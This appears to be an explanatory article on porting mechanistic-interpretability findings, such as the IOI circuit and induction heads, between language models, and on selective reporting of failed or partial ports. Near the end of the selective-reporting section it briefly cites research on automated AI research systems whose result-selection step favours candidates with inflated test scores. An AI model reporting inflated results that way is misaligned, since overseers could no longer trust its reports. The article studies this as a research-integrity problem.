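# Selective reporting and negative results when interpretability findings are ported to other language models

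## What it means to port a circuit finding, and how results go unreported

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The work is slow, and most detailed accounts describe a single model. One of the best known is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which covers GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper explains how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", which GPT-2 small prefers to "John" 99.3% of the time. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

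Two years later, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same mechanism in Pythia, a suite of open models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. They found most of it, but the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of component that GPT-2 small uses to detect the repeated name. Another type, which works against the right answer in GPT-2 small, helped in Pythia.

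Porting a finding means testing whether a claim first made about one model (the source model) holds in another (the target model). Researchers do this because they can't analyze every model by hand, and if mechanisms recur, work on a small, old model tells them something about larger ones. To judge how often mechanisms recur, readers need to know about the ports that failed as well as those that succeeded, but they see only the ports that somebody wrote up.

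### How researchers test and score a circuit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates a running vector for every token. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier token positions to later ones. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a specific task. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. Each head is labeled by its layer and its number within that layer, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

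Evidence for a circuit comes from intervening on the model. In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces a component's output and checks what the model can no longer do. Wang and colleagues found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on its average value. They instead replaced it with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name plays which role.

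Activation patching is more selective because it gives a component the activation it would have had on another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, divide the procedure into three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on a prompt without the relevant signal, and a third run that repeats one of these with a single component's activation taken from the other. Putting the corrupt activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the clean activation into a corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues corrupted the prompt by having Mary give the drink, so the right answer became "John".

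The usual summary score is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers by itself. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. The function m measures performance on the task. Theirs is a difference of logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens: it compares the right answer to the original prompt with the right answer to the altered one. So m(C) is the performance that remains when only the circuit runs normally.

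As a hypothetical example, suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 4. Then f = (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the full model's gain over the fully ablated model.

Other definitions of faithfulness give the same circuit different scores. Leaving out the baseline and dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.80. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as a distance between model and circuit, so lower is better, and the simplest version gives our invented circuit a 1. Even the ratio above can exceed 1, because GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out may do better than the whole model.

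A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same discovery method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with worse held-out behaviour scored higher on a common faithfulness measure.

### Rediscovering a circuit, or carrying it over

Tigges and colleagues rediscovered the IOI circuit from scratch in each Pythia model. They used an automated method to score every connection by its effect on the task, and kept the smallest set that reached 80% of the model's performance. To analyse the algorithm, they then tested heads for the behaviours that Wang and colleagues had described, counting a head only if it passed a 10% threshold on the relevant test and the model did worse without it. In a port like this, researchers use the GPT-2 result to decide what to look for,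 but not where to look.

The alternative is to carry something over directly, either a list of component indices or a set of importance scores. This is much cheaper. With bare head indices it is also close to meaningless, for a reason visible in the arithmetic. The output of an attention layer is a sum over its heads:

Attention(X) = head₁(X) + head₂(X) + … + headₕ(X)

Swapping two attention heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the sum of their outputs; *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the full derivation. Training therefore doesn't favor one slot over another, and which head ends up copying names depends on the random starting weights. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 does this. Pythia-160m also has 12 layers with 12 heads each, but its head 9.9 may do something different. Tigges and colleagues found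 that head 4.6 copied names in Pythia-160m but stopped partway through training while other heads took over, so an index can go out of date even within one model.

Layers run in sequence and can't be freely reordered, but *LEMON* (2026) points out that a layer's absolute number has no fixed meaning across models of different depth. Layer 6 is halfway up a 12-layer model and a quarter of the way up a 24-layer one.

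Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times per architecture, changing only the random seed. They matched each head, regardless of its index, to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. This captures only part of a head's function, because attention patterns show where a head attends but not what it writes. Still, the middle layers match worst even under these very favourable conditions, and a port between model families (groups of models that share a developer, architecture and training recipe) starts with models that are less alike.

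Importance scores from one model can be useful in another if they are first converted. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned a matrix that turns scores for the components of a small model into scores for those of a larger one. For Llama-3, they mapped 528 components of the 1-billion-parameter model onto 700 in the 3-billion one and measured the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows. A random matrix and a simple heuristic based on depth each scored 0.25. The learned matrix averaged 0.44 on tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.38 for scores computed directly in the target model. Results were weaker for larger gaps in size and much weaker for the Qwen-2.5 family.

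A good score might owe something to the target model alone, because the matrix learns from that model's own behaviour. Shao and colleagues checked this by scrambling the source scores. On five of their six tasks, the result fell to between 0.25 and 0.34. On the sixth, a set of easy science questions, scrambled scores still reached 0.40, while the real ones reached between 0.41 and 0.54 depending on the training tasks. For that task, the source circuit seems to contribute less than the headline result suggests. In every case, the method finds components that together restore the behaviour, but it doesn't show that each one does the job of its counterpart.

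### What has to correspond

If indices don't count, we need another way to decide whether two models have the same circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes on which mechanisms can correspond. The claims in the table are illustrations based on the name-copying heads of the IOI circuit.

| Axis | What corresponds | Example of a claim |
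|---|---|---|
| Functional | what the components do | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name to the output. |
| Developmental | when they appear in training | The heads appear after a few billion tokens in both models. |
| Positional | where they are, in absolute or relative terms | The heads are about two thirds of the way up in both models. |
| Relational | how they interact with other components | In both models the heads depend on earlier heads that mark the repeated name. |
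| Configurational | their geometry | The weights of the heads occupy the same region of weight space in both models. |

Trott regards function as the minimal standard and perhaps the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on the other axes makes the identification more convincing, and disagreement can be informative too. A finding can carry over better on one axis than on another. In Trott's Pythia experiment, the timing of one simple type of head was far more regular than its location. Location was more consistent in *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules given in the prompt. The layers that test the condition were at a relative depth of about 0.63 in one Gemma-3 model and 0.57 in a larger one, and at a comparable depth in Qwen3-8B.

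Little overlap between a source circuit and a target circuit does not by itself show that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, but a core shared by most of the prompt conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and connections that seemed specific to rare or common tokens worked regardless of token frequency. They conclude that discovery algorithms sample from a set of interchangeable subgraphs.

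Saying "the circuit transfers" is therefore incomplete without naming the axis, because the same data could support a functional claim and refute a positional one.

### Four outcomes

Once the claim is definite, a port can end in four ways.

A port is a match if every part of the claim holds in the target model, and a partial match if only some parts do. The Pythia port is a partial match if the claim is that GPT-2's whole circuit recurs, including its component types. It looks like a match if the claim is only that some heads copy the right name.

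A null result comes from a valid test that did not find the predicted effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) has an unusually explicit rule for deciding when a transfer has failed, although it concerns prompt variants within one model. The researchers run the circuit found on one variant on a second variant and compare its faithfulness with that of the second variant's own circuit. They count the transfer as failed if the first circuit is less faithful by more than the noise floor, which is the difference that repeated runs would produce anyway.

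An invalid run is a test that failed its own checks, so it counts neither for nor against the claim. The most common check is whether the model can do the task at all. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored 0.00 on addition, while Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.96, so someone who failed to find Llama's addition circuit in GPT-2 small would learn nothing about the circuit. Tigges and colleagues left Pythia-70m out of the IOI analysis because it never learned the task.

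The measuring tool also has to work. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, on one language and tested them on others. For four of the seventeen languages, the probe scored at or below chance in the language it was trained on, so there was nothing to transfer.

A write-up should include invalid runs. In *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026), a study of Mandarin and English grammar, the researchers settled on a measurement check before seeing any of the main study's results. Models that fail the check are "reported but not counted".

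It is not always clear whether a run gave a null result or was invalid. *Before the Choice* (2026) announced in advance a test of whether a probe could read an option the model did not choose. The model passed its competence check, but with 293 pairs of examples, the probe came out near chance. The paper recorded the hypothesis as not met and noted that the result was compatible with two explanations: the information might be inaccessible in the activations, or it might be there in a form the probe couldn't read. That seems right, because the announced test did fail, and finding out why needs a new experiment.

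### Four forms of selective reporting

Selective reporting means publishing results, models or measures according to how they came out. For ports it takes four main forms.

The simplest case is a null result that is never published. Someone searches a new model for a known circuit, doesn't find the expected heads even though the model does the task, and drops the project. Because the instruments may be at fault, a researcher who suspects a bug has a respectable reason not to publish, and may never check whether there was one.

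Results also go unreported when a team tries a circuit in several models and writes about only those where it worked. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) describes the equivalent problem in machine learning, where authors have a motive to pick datasets that suit their method, and argues that a larger pool of datasets makes false reporting easier. Suppose a loose criterion gives a false pass in one model out of five. A team that tries ten models, with independent results, has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting at least one false pass to report. Bali and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers often analyse single heads in isolation without establishing that they are representative.

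Leaving a model out is fine if researchers report the omission. Tigges and colleagues left Pythia-70m and the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit analysis, and they explained that they omitted the largest two because of the compute required.

A researcher can also choose the measure or the threshold after seeing the result. The invented circuit from earlier scores 0.75 with the baseline and 0.80 without it, so whether it meets a threshold of 80% depends on the formula. The differences can be larger in real cases. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how faithfulness is measured often produced significantly different scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those the algorithm had selected, inflated apparent accuracy by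 up to 0.85 points. Both conventions have defenders, and a paper can report a score under one without mentioning the other.

The last form is a partial match reported as a full one. This can happen even when every number is correct, because a title or abstract omits the exceptions. Later papers can also omit exceptions that the original reported openly. Tigges and colleagues state the differences between the Pythia models and GPT-2 small. In their survey of earlier work, Bayat Makou and colleagues at one point summarise the finding as consistent IOI circuits across Pythia scales. This is ordinary compression, and they mention elsewhere that individual components fluctuate, but they leave out the missing component type.

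By contrast, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, lists thirteen outcomes the researchers predicted in advance. Nine came out as predicted and one partly did. The paper reports the other three predictions as failures and keeps their original wording.

Selective reporting differs from misconduct, which involves fabricating or falsifying data or otherwise setting out to deceive. Hiding a model's contradictory results in order to mislead is misconduct. But most selective reporting probably requires no intent to deceive. A researcher who sincerely believes that the failed run was broken, or that the second metric was the better one all along, will skew the record in the same way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) applies the concept to AI systems that carry out machine-learning research by themselves. It tests whether the step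 that picks the final result keeps favouring candidates with inflated test scores when other evidence contradicts them. A badly designed selection rule is enough to cause this bias.

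## Induction heads across GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text has already contained "Mr Dursley" and the model reaches "Mr" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. Researchers have found them in many models, and Trott names them as particularly promising candidates for components that generalise. But papers differ in what they count as finding an induction head, and even more in what they think the heads do for the model, so it is harder than one might expect to judge whether a finding carries over to another model.

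### How the mechanism works

Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A comes up again at position 20. The model should now predict B. In the standard account, two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At position 6 it reads A from position 5 and adds that information to the vector for position 6, which now encodes both "this is B" and "the token before this was A".
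2. At position 20, the induction head, in a later layer, compares a query built from the current token with a key from every earlier position. The key at position 6 carries the information that A came just before, so it matches best and the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies what it finds. Its output raises the logit of B.

The rule works whatever A and B are, so researchers can test it on random tokens that the model has never seen together. Because the second head uses the first head's output, an ordinary model needs at least two layers to apply the rule.

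Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this requirement by changing the architecture. In their modified models, each key is a blend of two neighbouring keys:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number the model learns, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. Every position now carries some information about the token before it, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. One-layer models normally don't form induction heads or gain much from a longer context. With the blended keys, they did gain from a longer context, and two-layer models improved earlier in training than usual.

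GPT-2 may also implement induction in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position into the current token's residual stream. The induction head then shifts that position by one and attends to the token after the previous A. Their own models couldn't do this because they don't add positional information to the residual stream. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish the two implementations.

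For larger models, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Several later studies measure only the attention. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice, arguing that a high prefix-matching score identifies induction heads robustly and that copying scores distinguish them less clearly from other heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), however, a probe based on prefix matching alone was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than one that included the head's output.

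### What the 2022 evidence covered

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in the same short stretch of training when in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). The paper graded its evidence separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each position by itself), and large models.

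| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| The heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades fall because the experimental evidence gets weaker. In small attention-only models, ablations showed that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, ablations also reduced in-context learning, but attention and MLP layers might produce some of it jointly, and removing a head doesn't isolate that head's contribution. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. They relied on evidence that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, seen in at most 15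 snapshots per model, on examples of heads that also translated or matched abstract patterns, and on the resemblance to smaller models. They acknowledged that a shared cause could explain the timing. Models might learn at that point to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

They also listed exceptions. In a six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from ablating the others. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the correct token but had a negative copying score, meaning they made that token less likely.

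This was a frank account of early evidence and shouldn't be read as a current estimate of what large models do. Some later summaries leave out how it graded that evidence. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* credits the 2022 work with showing that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", but doesn't mention that the ablations were in small models.

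### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested the first half of the mechanism, the previous-token head. Pythia's developers have released nine training runs, differing in their random seed, for each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M sizes. Trott gave all 36 models ten English stories at 16 points in training and scored each head by its average attention from a token to the one immediately before it:

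R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

Strong previous-token attention emerged in all four sizes at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the highest score per model. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The positions of the strongest heads were less regular. Even among the 14M models, which differ only in their seed, these heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, and agreement between sizes was relatively low. The timing result held under a different measure, but the positional result changed.

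These scores measure where heads attend. Trott states that the study didn't investigate what the heads contribute to the model's predictions, so it can't show that the same working component recurs across models.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) ablated heads one at a time in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model and measured accuracy on an induction task. Removing any of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing any of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The three previous-token heads had the right attention pattern, but none was individually important. They might still matter as a group, or the model might depend on a different previous-token head.

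### Four heads in GPT-Neo

The clearest example of this problem is an informal result about GPT-Neo, an open model outside the GPT-2 series, that one researcher posted as a forum comment. The thread was about how GPT-Neo handles the IOI task and whether its heads take over for one another after an ablation.

The commenter gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. At position 14, for example, an induction head should attend to position 5, the position right after the earlier copy of the same token. Four heads in layer 6 had this pattern. The commenter then ablated them and recorded how the loss changed.

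| Head | Induction pattern | Ablated in the intact model | Ablated after removing 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Yes | Loss rises | (already removed) |
| 6.0, 6.6, 6.11 | Yes | Loss falls | Loss rises |

Lower loss means better predictions, so heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 made the intact model's predictions worse, although they attended to exactly the right place. When 6.1 was removed, the same three heads improved the model's predictions. The commenter guessed that the model uses their outputs differently in the two situations.

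A researcher who ports induction heads by attention pattern alone would count all four heads and report a full match. If the criterion also requires that ablating a head in the intact model raises the loss, only 6.1 passes. Ablating all four together would hide this difference. By the reported signs, removing 6.1 raises the loss and then removing the other three raises it further, so the group looks causally necessary and the heads' opposing effects don't show. The accurate record is a partial match, with a note on how the heads interact.

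The result needs a proper replication, since it comes from one informal experiment on 20-token sequences. The comment also describes only layer 6, and heads in other layers may have been copying too.

Redundancy generally makes ablations of single heads hard to interpret. In a small model trained for *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), many heads became strong induction heads, and removing any but the strongest barely affected performance. The others could together make up for the loss of even the strongest. The researchers called ablating single heads potentially misleading and got clearer results by switching off every head in the layer except one.

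Redundancy may also explain a split between model families in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). All eight small models in that study had a head with a very high prefix-matching score, from 0.869 to 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. The researchers ablated the top head in each model and compared the damage to copying with the damage from ablating 24 random heads. The effect was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family, even though the attention scores were nearly identical. GPT-2 might have more spare induction heads. Redundancy can explain why an ablation has no effect, but it can't by itself explain why removing three of GPT-Neo's heads improved the predictions.

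### Whether the heads drive few-shot learning

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives some worked examples of a task and the model completes the next one. Olsson and colleagues distinguished this from a second meaning, the difference in loss between two token positions. They chose to measure the loss difference, but the idea that induction heads drive few-shot learning still spread.

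*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two rival explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads, in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, four GPT-2 models from 117M to 1.6B, and Llama 2 7B. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had shown that the outputs of certain heads, averaged over few-shot prompts for a task, form a compact encoding of the task, and that adding this encoding to another run makes the model perform the task. Some of these heads in GPT-J, another open model, had no induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

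To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the worked examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much this helped the model produce the right answer. To find induction heads, they measured each head's attention on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by each score.

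The sets of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads barely overlapped. Seven models had no head in both sets, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. This is weak evidence in the smallest models, since the top 2% of Pythia-70M's 48 heads is about one head, so the overlap can only be 0% or 100%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for FV score. Ablating induction heads therefore also removes some heads with high FV scores.

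Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations had this flaw, and in them removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and sparing the top induction heads when removing FV heads. They tested 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt and ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads.

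With the exclusion rule, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In Pythia-70M, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

The ranking reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no significantly greater effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the strong causal evidence from small models in 2022, but that evidence came from different models, and none of those experiments deliberately left FV heads intact when removing induction heads.

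The results for FV heads also have exceptions. Llama 2 had very low FV scores, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest may be due to its architecture. They selected the top 2% of heads in every model, so they would have had "FV heads" to ablate in Llama 2 however low its scores were. They report that FV heads mattered more than induction heads in all 12 models, but among the large models, Llama 2 is where it's least clear that the selected heads are FV heads. Adding the extracted function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

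The result conflicts with an earlier port to a newer Llama model. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near random, and on language tasks the worked examples lost most of their benefit. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like this to the overlap between induction heads and FV heads. This is plausible because the effect in their own experiments shrank when they spared FV heads, but they didn't test Llama 3 and used different tasks. Rerunning the Llama-3-8B ablation while sparing FV heads would settle much of the disagreement.

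The choice of task probably matters too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models on synthetic token sequences, a task that mostly requires finding and reusing earlier tokens. Removing all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect on any of the three.

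The term "induction heads" has covered several different claims. Heads with the induction pattern exist in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama. There is reasonable causal evidence that they help copy repeated material, though there are odd cases like GPT-Neo. There is also causal evidence from some larger models that they reduce loss over a long context, though this effect seems to weaken with model size. The claim that they drive few-shot learning fails in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. A paper that found the attention pattern in Llama and wrote that the mechanism of in-context learning had transferred would have treated evidence for the first claim as evidence for the last. That inference can be wrong even if Olsson and colleagues' data are sound.

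Timing could mislead researchers in the same way. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. FV heads emerged at around step 16,000, and accuracy kept rising. Many FV heads had started with high induction scores and then lost them, but no head moved in the other direction. A researcher who looked only at the early coincidence would have credited induction heads with the improvement in accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads may be a stepping stone to FV heads.

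### A procedure can replicate without a shared circuit

Xu makes a comparatively strong claim of transfer, reporting that a circuit of three to six heads is causally necessary in every model tested, including GPT-2-style, Pythia and OLMo models. Xu selects heads that attend to the induction target at least 50 times more than a uniform baseline, ablates them as a group, and compares the damage with that from a matched random control in the same layers.

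In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, ablating six heads chosen by a related ranking cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for the random control. The evidence is weaker at a billion parameters because accuracy before any ablation was only 4.05% for Pythia 1B and 1.00% for OLMo 1B. If the OLMo figure comes from Xu's standard set of 2,000 sequences, it represents about 20 correct answers. That is far above guessing, but an ablation can reduce it very little.

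Xu also trained one small model with six seeds on a related retrieval task and found different heads each time. In a figure caption, Xu describes the result as clean, with one seed's heads having no effect on another seed's model. But in the detailed results, removing the heads identified in one seed's model cut a second model's accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, slightly more than removing the second model's own circuit did. The reverse test showed almost no effect. Xu discusses this asymmetry in the text but not in the caption.

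Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, had similar results but claimed much less. The study used a copying task in which GPT-2 small saw four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang first found that a natural way to code the ablation is wrong. It zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, so it removes part of every head's contribution. The faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated rankings of the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their top fives had no head in common. An error like this could produce either a failed port or a successful one.

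With the corrected method, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average. The average drop for 1,000 random sets of heads was 0.029 nats, or 0.051 when the sets came from the same layers.

Huang then ran the same procedure, unchanged, on DistilGPT2, a compressed six-layer relative of GPT-2.

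| Result | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the copying task | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Top five heads | 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3, 11.0 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 3.2, 5.0 |
| Average effect of ablating one | 0.412 nats | 0.586 nats |
| Same, random heads | 0.029 nats | 0.080 nats |
| Heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic? | Suggestive (p = 0.078) | Yes (p = 0.001) |

In both models, a small set of heads affects copying far more than random heads do, on examples not used to select them. Huang presents the rerun as support for the testing procedure and "not as evidence about a shared or universal" circuit, though it would have been easy to report it as an induction circuit that transfers. The study never established that the selected heads attend to the right token or copy it, so there is no basis for saying that they do the same job in both models. The one index on both lists,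 0.7, is not good evidence that they do, because each list has three heads from the 12 in layer 0, and two random picks of three would share at least one about 62% of the time.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Both models scored 0% on arithmetic, and Huang used log-probabilities to check whether the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for this unrelated task. The difference was clear in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small, the model where the work began. Huang had committed in advance to one larger GPT-2 run with 500 examples per task, and published the result, which further weakened the evidence that the heads were specific to copying (p = 0.274).

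## The indirect-object-identification circuit outside GPT-2 small

The IOI circuit has seven classes of heads, most of which depend on one another, whereas an induction head depends only on a previous-token head. A port of the IOI circuit can therefore reproduce some steps and fail at others. The best-documented ports are to GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia models. In both cases researchers found most of the circuit, but one class of heads had the opposite of its effect in GPT-2 small. There is much less evidence for GPT-Neo, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5.

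### The circuit on one sentence

Wang and colleagues describe what GPT-2 small does with a simple rule: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads carry out this rule at particular tokens:

1. At "went", previous-token heads add the information that the token before it was "John".
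2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route. They use the information from step 1 to find "went", which also points back to the first "John".
3. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal that this name is a repeat. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
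4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
5. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" too, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, so that mistakes cost the model less.
6. Backup name movers take over the copying if the regular name movers are missing.

In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works. This role is unusual for induction heads, which on the standard account should make "went" more likely after the second "John".

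The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output and lets the change affect everything downstream, whereas path patching lets it reach only chosen receivers, such as the final logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary", which made them candidates for name movers. The researchers next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. They then looked for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads.

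They also tested what each class of head does. For the name movers, they ran a name's internal representation through the head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the five most likely output tokens. All three name movers passed this test more than 95% of the time, while an average head passed less than 20%.

The circuit also has two negative name movers and eight backups. The remaining nine of its 26 heads detect the repeat. Wang and colleagues gave the total as 28 in an earlier abstract, so even the size of the source circuit changed a little between versions.

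### How complete the original is

Researchers who port the circuit start from this account and its gaps. The full model prefers the right name by an average of 3.56 logits, and the circuit alone comes within 0.46 of that, so Wang and colleagues put its faithfulness at 87%. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads comes within 0.1, so it is more faithful by this measure even though it omits heads that the model demonstrably uses.

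They therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do the same damage to both. For any set of heads K inside the circuit C, they computed

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where M is the full model and F is the average preference for the right name. The score was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst case head by head, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original preference. The model evidently has other ways to do the task that the circuit doesn't include. The sets that exposed them usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

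Wang and colleagues also did not explain what the MLPs contribute, and they left every MLP in place throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first left performance good, but removing all of those MLPs together made the model unable to do the task.

One of the paper's authors later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The researcher specifies which paths through the network should matter, replaces the activations on all other paths with activations from sentences with different names, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. On average, 50% of the preference for the right name survived, but only 22% did when the test also restricted the paths through the MLPs. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 sentences, though, the standard error of each average is about 6 points, so chance can't explain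 the gap to 87%.

The author suggested two reasons for the gap. One is that swapping in activations from another sentence does more damage than swapping in an average. The other is that causal scrubbing tests individual paths, while the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads. The results lowered the author's confidence in the explanation, but not enough to strongly question the paper's claims, which seems fair. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits, including the IOI circuit, and reached a compatible general result. Circuits hard-coded into a model met its ideal criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

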